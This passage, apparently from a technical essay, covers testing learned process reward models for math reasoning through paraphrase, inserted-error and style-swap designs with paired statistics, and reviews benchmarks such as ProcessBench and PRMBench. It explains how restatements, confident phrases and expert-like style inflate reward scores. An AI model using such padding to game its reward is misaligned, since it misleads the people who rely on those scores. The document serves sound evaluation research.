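| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

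The confident phrases, which most resemble the expert's phrase in the two-feature example, hardly affected the correlations. But correlation is a poor measure of this kind of fault. If every policy trace in the example gained the phrase, the correlation between reward and correctness would rise from 0.74 to 1, because the traces would no longer differ in style. Shihab and colleagues therefore also counted the solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth. Confident phrases raised the score by that much for 13.9% of solutions with the Qwen model and 2.8% with RLHFlow-PRM, with the other three models in between.

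Restatements raised the Qwen model's score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions. The arithmetic of averaging helps to explain this. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and m new steps have an average score of q, the score of the whole solution changes by

m / (k + m) × (q − r).

If an incorrect six-step solution has an average step score of 0.4, adding three restatements that score 0.7 each raises its average to 0.5. The same addition lowers the average of a correct six-step solution from 0.9 to 0.83. The gap between the two shrinks from 0.5 to 0.33, although neither solution's reasoning has changed.

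The Qwen model may also have looked stable in *Reward Under Attack* because Tiwari and colleagues took the lowest step score as the model's score for a solution, whereas Shihab and colleagues took the average. Extra steps with good scores raise an average but not a minimum. Fanconi and colleagues reranked traces by their average reward, so padding could raise those scores too.

Score changes after reordering are harder to interpret because reordering steps more often breaks the reasoning. Three annotators, who did not know the scores, checked 500 altered solutions and found the reasoning intact in 96.4% of those with restatements and 98.9% of those with confident phrases, but only 88.7% of those with reordered steps. They checked only a sample, so the full set probably still contains some broken reorderings, which should receive lower scores.

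None of these reward models learned from expert traces. Process reward models learn from labels on steps, and when the same writer produces both correct and incorrect steps, style is a poor guide to the label. A discriminator is trained to identify who wrote a trace, so its scores will probably depend more on wording than the process reward models' scores did.

### What else a paraphraser changes

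A paraphraser usually changes more than the tester asks it to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with preference reward models in *RATE*. When they asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a text from positive to negative or back, it nearly always corrected typos as well. Comparing the original with the rewritten text therefore measures the combined effect of changing the sentiment and correcting the typos.

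The same can happen with reasoning traces. In the two-feature example, suppose a paraphraser removes the phrase from a correct expert trace but also typesets the formulas, and the reward gives 1.5 points for typesetting. The score then falls by 3.64 instead of 5.14, and the ratio of the drop to the gap appears to be 1.4 instead of 2.

To fix this, Reber and colleagues propose rewriting the text twice and comparing only the two rewrites. In the example, the first rewrite removes the phrase and the second puts it back. Both rewrites have typeset formulas, so subtracting the first one's score from the second's gives the phrase's true effect, 5.14. For a trace that starts without the phrase, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

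This procedure provably gives the right answer on average under two main conditions. The paraphraser's side effects must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the feature under study. For example, GPT-4o's typo correction meets the first condition because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the sentiment.

Reasoning traces can easily violate the first condition. A paraphraser that expands terse notation into full sentences may add a missing step, and one that shortens full sentences may delete one. Rewriting twice does not cancel these changes, so the tester still has to compare the steps of both rewrites. The second condition holds exactly for the example reward, where correctness and style contribute separate terms. It fails for a discriminator's raw probability, which can barely rise once it is near 1, so it is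 better to measure changes in the logit.

The method also requires the tester to name a feature that can be present or absent. "Reword this" is too vague because no opposite instruction would restore the original wording. "Write the calculation in full sentences" and "write only the equations" are opposites, so they make a usable test if the rewrites keep the same steps.

An expert trace that has been reworded twice may still keep the expert's method, order of steps and habit of checking the answer. If the discriminator recognises the expert by those features, its score may hardly change, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it ignores style. As a precaution, the tester can train a separate classifier to tell correct expert traces from correct policy traces, then apply it to the reworded ones. If the classifier still identifies the source of most of them, an unchanged score is only weak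 evidence that the discriminator ignores style.

A paraphraser can also repair a wrong step or break a valid one. Starting from correct traces mostly prevents repairs, which would raise the score because the reasoning had improved. To catch broken steps, a program can recompute each equation and compare the numbers in the two versions, but it will miss a step whose equation is still right but whose explanation is now wrong. A person or a second model needs to check the explanations.

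### Statistics for pairs of traces

The analysis should use the difference in score between each trace and its rewording. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for this in *Reward Auditor* and applied it to 26 preference-based reward models. For each pair of a better and a worse response, they turned the difference in scores into a probability that the reward model prefers the better one. They then measured how much this probability fell when the prompt or the responses changed.

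Their test relies on a symmetry. If a change has no systematic effect, a fall of 0.1 is as likely as a rise of 0.1, so reversing the signs of some differences at random should not matter. The procedure does this B times and counts the number of times, c, that the reversed data give a t-statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

A reward model fails only if the p-value is small and the *effect size* exceeds a tolerance that the tester chooses. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Replacing words in chat responses with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.45. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code.

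This effect size measures how consistent a change is, not how much it matters. The Skywork process reward model in *Reward Under Attack* lost 0.02 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives an effect size of 0.4. That is near the top of the range for synonyms, but a loss of 0.02 would matter little if correct and incorrect traces were 0.5 points apart. It is therefore better to set the tolerance as a share of that gap.

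A test with few pairs can miss a large effect, so a large p-value does not show that the reward is stable. To support stability, the tester should compute a confidence interval for the change and require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. For example, if the tester accepts changes of up to 10% of the gap, an interval from −4% to +6% would support stability, while one from −15% to +20% would be inconclusive.

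Testers may also report the share of pairs whose score stays within the tolerance. If this share is 90% among 200 independent pairs, its 95% confidence interval is

90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 90% ± 4.2 percentage points.

But pairs from the same problem are rarely independent. Suppose the 200 pairs consist of four traces for each of 50 problems, and the results for traces of the same problem correlate at 0.5. The variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 200 pairs are only as informative as 80 independent ones, and the margin grows to 6.6 points. A sign-reversal test should reverse the signs of all the pairs from one problem together. Zang and colleagues reverse each pair's sign separately, which is appropriate only when the pairs are independent. For a fixed number of traces, covering more problems is usually better than rewording more traces of each.

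Testing many changes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a reward model responds to none of ten independent changes, the chance that at least one test has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Across 26 such models, the tester should expect 13 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. With ten tests and a limit of 5%, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.005 times its rank, and reports that effect and all those with smaller p-values.

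Zang and colleagues use a version that sets looser thresholds for groups of changes where real effects seem common. This suits their data, because changes to the responses affected the models more often than changes to the prompts did.

Such corrections are for testers who want to claim that particular changes affect the score. A tester who wants to claim that the reward is stable under all ten changes needs no correction, because all ten intervals have to lie within the tolerance. If a tester applied a correction when searching for faults and then counted the unreported effects as passes, an unstable reward would look better than it is.

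### Why a constant score passes

A reward that gave every trace the same score would pass the paraphrase test with any paraphraser and any number of pairs. RLHFlow-PRM comes close to this in *EST-PRM*. Each of the three changes raised its score by more than a tenth for at most 3% of solutions. None noticeably reduced its correlation with correctness, but that correlation was only 0.10 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Shihab and colleagues give the same explanation.

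A reward trained to give paraphrases similar scores is more likely to score every trace the same, since a constant score fully satisfies that training objective. Dividing the score change after rewording by the gap between correct and incorrect traces reveals a constant reward, because the gap is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the gap is small but not zero, the ratio will be unreliable, and the tester should report the gap and its confidence interval separately.

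A reward that is not constant can also pass for the wrong reason. If it depended only on the final answer, it would have a large gap and would not change with the wording, but it would give the baker's trace with two cancelling mistakes the same score as a valid trace.

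## Does the score fall when an error is inserted in expert style?

The inserted-error test adds one deliberate mistake to an expert trace, which should clearly lower its score. Both versions share the expert's phrases, layout and length, so a reward that measures only style gives them almost the same score. A reward that gives every trace the same score also fails this test, though it passes the paraphrase test.

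### Corrupting one short trace

The expert's trace for the baker contains two calculations, 4 × 12 = 48 rolls before the sale and 48 − 30 = 18 rolls after it. The table shows five ways to insert an error into the trace.

| Error | Edited part of the trace | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "The baker has 4 × 12 = 46 rolls." | The product is 48 |
| Wrong operator | "The baker has 4 + 12 = 48 rolls." | The sum is 16 |
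| Wrong inference | "After the sale, 48 + 30 = 78 rolls remain." | The sum is right, but a sale reduces the stock |
| Missing step | The sentence with 4 × 12 = 48 is gone | Nothing explains where 48 comes from |
| Circular step | "After the sale, 18 rolls remain, because 18 is the number left." | The reason repeats the conclusion |

A short program can insert wrong numbers and operators, and a calculator is enough to find them. Finding a wrong inference takes some understanding of the problem when the equation itself is true. Missing and circular steps need not contain a false equation either. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to mark errors in mathematical solutions, using a similarly broad definition that covered wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions or justifications. A reward may respond to some kinds of error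 but not others, so the tester should report results for each kind separately.

As in the paraphrase test, the drop in score is easiest to interpret as a share of the score gap between correct and incorrect traces. The tester can also report how often the corrupted version scores lower than the original, which happens about half the time if the reward ignores errors. The statistics for paired traces are the same as in the paraphrase test.

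The two-feature reward depends only on the answer and the phrase, so its score falls if the inserted error changes the final answer. But if the tester changes 48 to 46 in the first calculation and keeps "The answer is 18", the score stays at +3.35.

### Isolated and carried-through errors

An error is *isolated* if the rest of the trace is unchanged, and *carried through* if the later steps and the answer follow from it. An isolated error usually creates a contradiction. In "4 × 12 = 46 rolls. After the sale, 48 − 30 = 18", a reward could detect the mismatch between 46 and 48 without checking the multiplication. Carrying the error through removes the contradiction but makes the final answer wrong, which a discriminator that can solve the problem itself could detect without reading the steps.

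The tester can separate these explanations by scoring four versions of the trace.

| First calculation | Later steps use 48, answer 18 | Later steps use 46, answer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | Valid | Contradiction and wrong answer |
| 4 × 12 = 46 | Wrong product and contradiction | Wrong product and wrong answer |

Each corrupted version contains two of the three faults. Let M be the drop in score that a wrong product causes, C the drop from a contradiction and A the drop from a wrong answer. If the effects add, the drops from the valid trace are

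isolated error: d₁ = M + C
contradiction with a wrong answer: d₂ = C + A
carried-through error: d₃ = M + A

and therefore

M = (d₁ + d₃ − d₂) / 2.

Suppose the drops are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.6. Then M is 0.4, C is 1.6 and A is 0.2. A tester who tried only the isolated error would see a drop of 2.0 and might conclude that the reward tracks correct arithmetic, although four-fifths of the drop comes from the contradiction.

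A reward should penalise contradictions. But a writer who gets 46 by mistake normally uses 46 in later steps, so most mistakes in a policy's own traces will be carried forward without a contradiction. A reward that detects only contradictions would miss these mistakes.

### Locating errors with a reward learned from expert traces

In the revised version of their study, Fanconi and colleagues tested whether their learned rewards fall where an error occurs. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B model on the expert traces and took GSM8K traces with correct answers from it. In each trace, they swapped an operator or changed a number but kept the final answer. They then found the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens and counted a hit if it was close enough to the edit.

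The table gives the hit rates for discriminators built on three language models, with the chance rates in brackets. The interval reward gives only one score per 15 tokens, so it has no separate result for a distance of one token.

| Discriminator | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
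| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The best result, 86.1%, is 30.1 points above chance. Chance is high here because a short solution has few blocks of 15 tokens. The interval reward for Llama3.1-8B covers 68% of the distance between chance and a perfect score. The dense reward covers 71% with the same tolerance, so it is no worse at finding errors despite its lower hit rate.

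A clash with later steps is also least likely to explain the results within one token, because the discriminator scores each token using only the text up to that point. In "4 × 12 = 46 rolls. After the sale, 48", the score for 46 cannot depend on 48, so the contradiction can lower the reward only several tokens after the edit. A seven-token tolerance might include that later drop, but a one-token tolerance mostly excludes it. The edited number could still clash with something earlier, such as the question or a previous result.

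A more serious limitation is that the discriminator was trained on similar errors. For the GSM8K training, Fanconi and colleagues flipped operators, shifted numbers by small random amounts and swapped the final answer with an intermediate number, then labelled the altered traces as negative examples. The test therefore shows that the discriminator can detect familiar kinds of error in new traces. Testing whether it has learned anything more general would require withholding one kind of error from training and inserting it only in the test.

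A hit rate also omits two things that matter for training. It doesn't measure false alarms, because even a valid trace has a largest drop. It also doesn't measure the change in the whole trace's score, which may be small even when the drop is sharp. If the reward falls by 3 points for five tokens of a 60-token trace and then recovers, the average falls by only 0.25. Fanconi and colleagues train the policy on the average, so a tester should report that change too.

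They also show an example of a natural error, which the policy made itself. The dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B stays positive on the valid steps, drops sharply at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4" and stays low afterwards. The equation is true, so the mistake must lie in how it applies to the problem. This is encouraging because the error has no flipped operator or altered number that would make it easy to detect, but it is a single example.

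### Errors that only the question reveals

A trace can be consistent and free of false equations and still solve the wrong problem. A tester can create this error by changing the question and leaving the trace unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues tried this on the two process reward models from their rewording test. In one example, the solution assumes a 3-mile walk to work, but the altered question gives the distance as 8 miles. The table compares the average changes in score with the effect of harmless extra words.

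| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless extra words in the solution | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question exchanged for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two models fail on different attacks. The Skywork model responded weakly to false assumptions. The Qwen model responded strongly on average, but unevenly. Many of its scores fell by nearly the full range of 1, while many others hardly changed.

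Their account of exchanged questions is inconsistent. They write that the Skywork model reliably penalised the mismatch, with changes clustering around −0.8, and that the Qwen model largely failed to detect it. But their table of averages, the source of the figures above, shows a larger fall for Qwen. It also gives Skywork an average change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25. At most 15% of the changes can then be −0.8 or lower, so the cluster and the average can't both be right. The evidence that the Qwen model misses exchanged questions is therefore weaker than the evidence that the Skywork model misses false assumptions.

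Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, examined in more detail how the question affects scores from Skywork and RLHFlow reward models. They sampled 32 solutions for each problem and measured how much the score changed when they removed or altered part of the input. Removing the question changed scores least. Removing the second half of the solution usually changed them more, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also had a large effect, especially on GSM8K.

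Removing the question also made little difference to reranking. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.4% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Using a small Skywork reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the reward model was not given the question. When the reward model was given the question but not the first half of each solution, accuracy was 65.5%. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the changes in score.

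Xu and colleagues infer that reward models' scores depend more on a solution's coherence and completeness than on whether it answers the question. The large effect of changing the question's numbers fits this reading, because the new numbers contradict those in the solution, while removing the question creates no contradiction. However, a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. The baker's trace contains 4, 12 and 30, so a reader can check both calculations without the question. Removing the question could therefore have a small effect even if a reward model checks the steps carefully. Cutting a solution short also differs from inserting an error, since an unfinished solution arguably deserves a different score.

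Neither study tested a reward learned from expert traces. A discriminator may need the question even less than these models do, because it can often tell from the trace alone whether it came from an expert. A simple test would be to change a number in the question, leave the expert trace untouched, and check whether the score falls.

### Invalid reasoning with a right answer

A reward model might detect most errors by recognising wrong answers. To rule this out, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (*An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, 2026) assembled 1,001 mathematics problems with solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. They made the reasoning invalid by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, removing a premise from the question, or having the language model Gemini 3 Flash write a circular argument. They tested three process reward models and one model, Jev, that grades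 a solution as a whole. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| Solutions | Share graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, right answer | 79.3–89.8% |
| Invalid reasoning, wrong answer | 69.5–93.8% |
| Invalid reasoning, right answer | 41.6–67.8% |
| Circular reasoning, right answer | 74–91% |
| Missing step, right answer | 18–49% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did best of the four models on invalid reasoning with a right answer. It graded 67.8% of these solutions correctly, compared with 93.8% when the answer was also wrong. Sun and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. On the flawed solutions that the model accepted, the lowest step score averaged above 0.8, as it did on valid solutions. A badly chosen threshold therefore isn't the only reason the model accepted them.

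The two sets differ in more than whether the answer is right. The solutions with wrong answers contain whatever plausible mistakes Gemini 3 Flash produced, while those with right answers contain omissions, shuffled steps and empty arguments, which may be harder to detect whatever the answer is. Sun and colleagues have more direct evidence for language models that grade solutions in words. When they replaced such a model's internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, many of its verdicts changed. They did not try this on the process reward models.

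The rejection rates for solutions with missing steps also need to be compared with how often the same model rejects valid solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the best result, rejecting 49% of solutions with missing steps and 20.7% of valid ones, so it did respond to missing steps to some extent. Sun and colleagues describe 49% as close to chance, but every solution in this group is flawed, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The lowest result, 18%, is within the range of rejection rates for valid solutions, 10.2% to 20.7%, so that model may hardly have responded at all.

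People find missing steps difficult too. Sun and colleagues asked 195 adults to grade solutions to grade-school problems. The adults correctly judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, but did little better than chance when a step was missing. Some readers will fill in a small gap without considering it an error. A reward that accepts such a gap is less worrying than one that accepts a false inference, and a tester should delete only steps that are needed to explain a later number.

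Testers who use a language model to confirm that a corruption broke the reasoning face the same problem. Sun and colleagues had nine language models grade the flawed solutions with a detailed rubric. The most accurate, Claude Fable 5, gave full marks to 16.6% of them, and GPT 5 gave full marks to 48.4%. Human reviewers should therefore check at least a sample of the corruptions.

Sun and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash write 240 solutions that imitate the tone, notation and layout of the originals but carry a mistake through to a wrong answer. One solution states that 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000 and then correctly divides 12,000 by 6. These solutions come close to the ideal test case of a carried-through error in expert style. Five language models detected between 89% and nearly 100% of the errors, so their difficulty with solutions that reach right answers does not come from an inability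 to notice flaws in a familiar style. The same method would suit a test of learned rewards if the tester also included errors that leave the answer right.

### Scores by type of error

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of errors in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o insert the errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels on each step. Their score combines performance on valid and erroneous steps. Random guessing gives 50, and human graders reached 83.8. The table shows averages for 14 open process reward models.

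| Inserted fault | Average score |
|---|---|
| False statement made with great confidence | 64.2 |
| False statement | 61.5 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 |
| Rule from another domain | 56.3 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 |
| Redundant step | 50.5 |

The models did best on false statements and barely better than guessing on faults that involve no false statement. A low score on redundant steps is not a defect in a reward for correctness, since an unnecessary step can be valid. Human volunteers checked a tenth of the test cases and judged over 92% of the modifications correct, so faulty test cases cannot explain why the models scored so far below humans.

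Some models accepted most steps, including erroneous ones. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of valid steps correctly but only 21.2% of erroneous ones. The figures for a model from the RLHFlow family were 95.0% and 13.0%. Both models would look stable in a test that used only valid traces, such as the paraphrase test.

These scores had almost no relation to how well the models selected answers. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, worse than guessing, but it was the second best of seven models at reranking (choosing among eight solutions). Song and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can rerank well even if it can't detect flawed steps. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the seven models' reranking accuracies were within 2.4 points of each other, so there was little variation for any score to predict.

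### Unlikely text and harmless edits

The results for circular reasoning illustrate another confound. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 91% of Sun and colleagues' circular solutions, but scored only 55.1 on circular reasoning in Song and colleagues' benchmark. These are different measures, and the errors also differ. Song and colleagues inserted circular reasoning into otherwise ordinary solutions, while Sun and colleagues had a model write the whole argument in inflated academic prose, with invented principles such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The reward model may have rejected some of Sun and colleagues' solutions because they do not read like mathematics.

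Inserted arithmetic errors have the same weakness in a milder form. Experts almost never write "4 × 12 = 46", so the text is improbable as well as wrong. A discriminator built on a language model could lower its score for any improbable text, valid or not. *Surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, measures how improbable the token is. If a language model assigns 48 a probability of 0.98 and 46 a probability of 0.001, their surprisals are 0.02 and 6.9. A rare but harmless word with a probability of 0.001 has the same surprisal as the error.

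The control is a harmless edit of equal size at the same place. The tester can write "12 × 4 = 48" instead of "4 × 12 = 48", or replace an ordinary word with a rare synonym. Another option is to change the number of rolls per tray to 13 in both the question and the trace and recalculate, so that the trace contains different numbers but no error. The effect of the error is then

score with the harmless edit − score with the error.

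Suppose the original trace scores 3.0, the harmless version 2.2 and the corrupted version 1.8. The error appears to lower the score by 1.2 points, but a harmless edit lowers it by 0.8, so only 0.4 points are due to the error. To make the comparison fair, the tester should choose harmless edits with about the same surprisal as the errors, measured with a language model other than the discriminator.

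Tiwari and colleagues' results include a partial control of this kind. Subtracting the score drop caused by harmless extra words from the drop caused by a false assumption leaves 0.12 points with the Skywork model and 0.77 with the Qwen model. This accounts for added length but not for surprisal, because padding such as "in order to solve for the variable x" is much more predictable than an assumption that nothing before it suggests. Fanconi and colleagues compared their hit rates with chance, not with harmless edits, so unlikely text could explain part of their result.

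### Natural errors

Errors that a policy makes by itself largely avoid this confound, because they were likely outputs of the policy. Later steps also usually build on them. However, someone has to find these errors. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions that twelve language models had written to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which fewer than three experts agreed, so the most debatable errors are missing.

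They asked only for the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 instead of 3 and then applies valid rules to 2, the later steps are valid reasoning from a wrong value. Anyone who tests a reward by inserting an error and carrying it through the rest of the solution has the same difficulty, and should likewise judge the reward mainly by its response to the first wrong step.

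Zheng and colleagues calculate the share a of flawed solutions in which a model identifies the first error, and the share b of valid solutions that it accepts. They combine the two as

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A model that accepts everything has an F1 of zero. One that accepts 95% of valid solutions but finds only 20% of the errors has an F1 of 33%, although the plain average of the two rates is 57.5%. F1 also includes false alarms, which a localisation hit rate leaves out. To apply it to a learned reward, the tester has to choose a score below which a step counts as wrong, and should choose it using problems outside the test set.

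The process reward models of 2024 handled natural errors poorly on hard problems. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 70.8% on GSM8K but 21.0% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The F1 of a Qwen model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels fell less, from 68.2% to 44.3%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used the same benchmark and found a very low F1 for a reward model trained on automatically inferred step labels. Rewards learned from expert traces are also learned without human step labels, so success with inserted errors on GSM8K is weak evidence that they could locate natural errors in harder mathematics.

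Among the benchmark's solutions with right answers, the experts found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from the competition problems in MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. When a discriminator learns from answer agreement, as in Fanconi and colleagues' revised method, a policy trace with a flawed step and a right answer counts as a positive example. Such traces are probably too rare to matter on grade-school arithmetic, but on olympiad problems they could make up half of the policy's positive examples, and the discriminator would learn to reward the kind of error that this test inserts.

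## Does the reward still prefer correct traces written in another model's style?

The style-swap test checks whether the reward scores a right trace in another model's style above a wrong trace in the expert's style. A policy in training produces both kinds of trace, but the paraphrase test changes only a trace's wording and the inserted-error test changes only its reasoning, so neither compares the two. For each problem, the tester prepares a right and a wrong trace in each style and scores all four. The two-feature reward gives the right trace in the other model's style −1.79 and the wrong trace in the expert's style +0.81, so it prefers the wrong one.

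### Reading the four scores

Statisticians call this a *crossed design* because it combines every level of one factor with every level of the other. The letters stand for the average scores of the four kinds of trace.

| | Expert's style | Other model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Right | a | c |
| Wrong | b | d |

Three quantities summarise them:

effect of correctness: K = ((a − b) + (c − d)) / 2
effect of style: S = ((a − c) + (b − d)) / 2
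interaction: I = (a − b) − (c − d)

K is the average gain from being right, and S is the average gain from the expert's style. The interaction is the difference between what correctness adds in the expert's style and what it adds in the other style. Subtracting S from K gives

K − S = c − b,

which is the comparison between the right trace in the other style and the wrong trace in the expert's. The right trace therefore wins on average exactly when correctness is worth more than style. For the two-feature reward, K is 2.54, S is 5.14 and I is zero.

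A reward can pass this comparison and still barely separate right from wrong in the other model's style. Suppose the averages are a = 3.0, b = 0.5, c = 0.8 and d = 0.7. Then K is 1.3 and S is 1.0, so the right trace in the other style scores 0.3 higher than the wrong trace in expert style. The reward also passes the inserted-error test, because an error in expert style lowers the score by 2.5. But in the other model's style, a right trace scores only 0.1 more than a wrong one. The difference between these two gaps is the interaction, 2.4. The reward separates right from wrong almost entirely in the expert's style, so it would be nearly useless for a policy that writes like the other model.

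If the four scores vary independently and by the same amount, the standard error of the interaction I is twice that of K, so the tester needs four times as many problems for the same precision. The interaction also depends on the scale. The two-feature reward has no interaction in logits, but when we convert its scores to probabilities, correctness adds 0.27 in the expert's style and only 0.13 in the other. The conversion doesn't change which of two traces scores higher, so the tester should also report how often the correct trace in the other style outscores the wrong trace in the expert's.

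### Natural traces and rewritten traces

The simplest way to obtain another style is to sample traces from a third model and sort them by correctness. These traces have the model's full natural style, but they may also use other methods, skip steps or explain less clearly. This design would not separate these differences from style.

An expert that is right 95% of the time also produces few wrong traces, and most of them will be on hard problems. A tester might therefore insert errors into expert traces but use natural errors from the third model. If the reward detects one kind of error more easily than the other, the result will look like an interaction between correctness and style.

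To keep the content fixed, the tester asks the third model to rewrite a correct solution and a corrupted version of it in its own style without changing any step. As in the paraphrase test, someone has to check that the rewriter hasn't fixed the mistake. The expert-style versions should also go through a rewriter, so that the side effects of rewriting appear in all four traces.

A rewritten trace may keep some of the expert's style. Whatever remains makes the two styles more alike, so the test underestimates the effect of style and the reward looks better than it is. Research on identifying the source of a text gives some idea of how much style survives rewriting.

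In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier to name the model that wrote each response, then repeated the experiment with altered text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Text | Accuracy on new responses |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
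| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify which model wrote most responses, yet paraphrasing and translation, which change the words, lower the accuracy of identification by less than six points. Sun and colleagues infer that the models also differ in what they say. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites earlier research on authorship with similar results.

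These accuracies are only indirect evidence about residues in a style-swap test. The researchers trained a new classifier for each kind of altered text, so the accuracies show that information about the source survives, but a discriminator trained on the original text might not use it. They also used chat responses, where the model largely chooses what to include. A solution with fixed steps leaves the model less choice, so its residues are probably weaker. A source classifier can check for residues, as in the paraphrase test. If it still attributes many of the rewritten traces to the expert, the swap was incomplete.

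The tester can use each method to check the other. If the reward scores wrong expert-style traces higher than correct natural traces from the third model, but not higher than correct rewritten ones, then either the rewriting left too much of the expert's style or the natural traces also differ in method or quality.

### Choosing the other model

Rewriting correct traces in a third model's style tests whether the reward is reliable on text from neither the expert nor the policy. The policy's own style can't test this, because the discriminator has trained on it. In theory, the score of a trace in the third style is still log(pE/pθ). But if neither the expert nor the policy would be likely to write it, both probabilities are tiny and the training data contain almost no information about them. The score then depends on how the discriminator generalises.

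Some third models write much like one of the sources. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text, leaving out one model at a time. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Models from the same family can also be hard to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

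Shared training data have a similar effect. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A third model that learned from the expert's outputs would be a poor choice, because rewriting the expert's traces in its style might change very little. It is safer to use several models whose text a classifier can distinguish from both the expert's and the policy's.

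### Matching length and method

Length is part of style, so a tester who wants to know whether anything else about style matters can give all four traces about the same number of tokens. If the styles differ too much for that, the tester can match the lengths of the correct and incorrect traces within each style. Any effect of length then appears in S and not in K.

The models' styles still differ after matching. When Sun and colleagues asked four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the accuracy of identifying which model wrote an answer fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%. A second run with natural lengths will show how much length adds to the effect of style.

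The solution method must be treated separately because changing it changes the steps. For the baker's problem, the expert multiplies 4 by 12 and subtracts 30. Another writer might reason that 30 rolls are two full trays and 6 more, so two trays less 6 rolls remain, or 24 − 6 = 18. This method is valid, but the expert's traces used to learn the reward might not include it.

The tester can keep the method fixed by listing the required calculations in order and rejecting any rewritten trace that departs from the list. The tester can check the effect of the method itself by writing the unfamiliar solution in the expert's style. If the solution scores well in the expert's style but poorly in the third model's, the reward is penalizing the style, and if it scores poorly in both, the reward undervalues the method.

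A reward that favours a style mainly encourages the policy to change its wording, while one that favours a single method may lead the policy to abandon valid approaches, including some that work where the expert's method fails. Averaging the two faults would hide which one needs fixing.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests preference reward models on responses that vary in both correctness and style. Each of its 1,327 prompts, which cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, has three correct and three incorrect responses. Each set of three includes a concise response, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

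GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses. For each mathematics problem, Liu and colleagues sampled several solutions and kept one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make the plain versions and summarised the plain versions to make the concise ones.

Each prompt allows nine comparisons between a right and a wrong response. *Normal* accuracy covers pairs in the same style, *Easy* accuracy covers pairs where the right response is more elaborate, and *Hard* accuracy covers pairs where the wrong response is more elaborate. The table shows four of the nearly 40 models. Guessing would score 50%.

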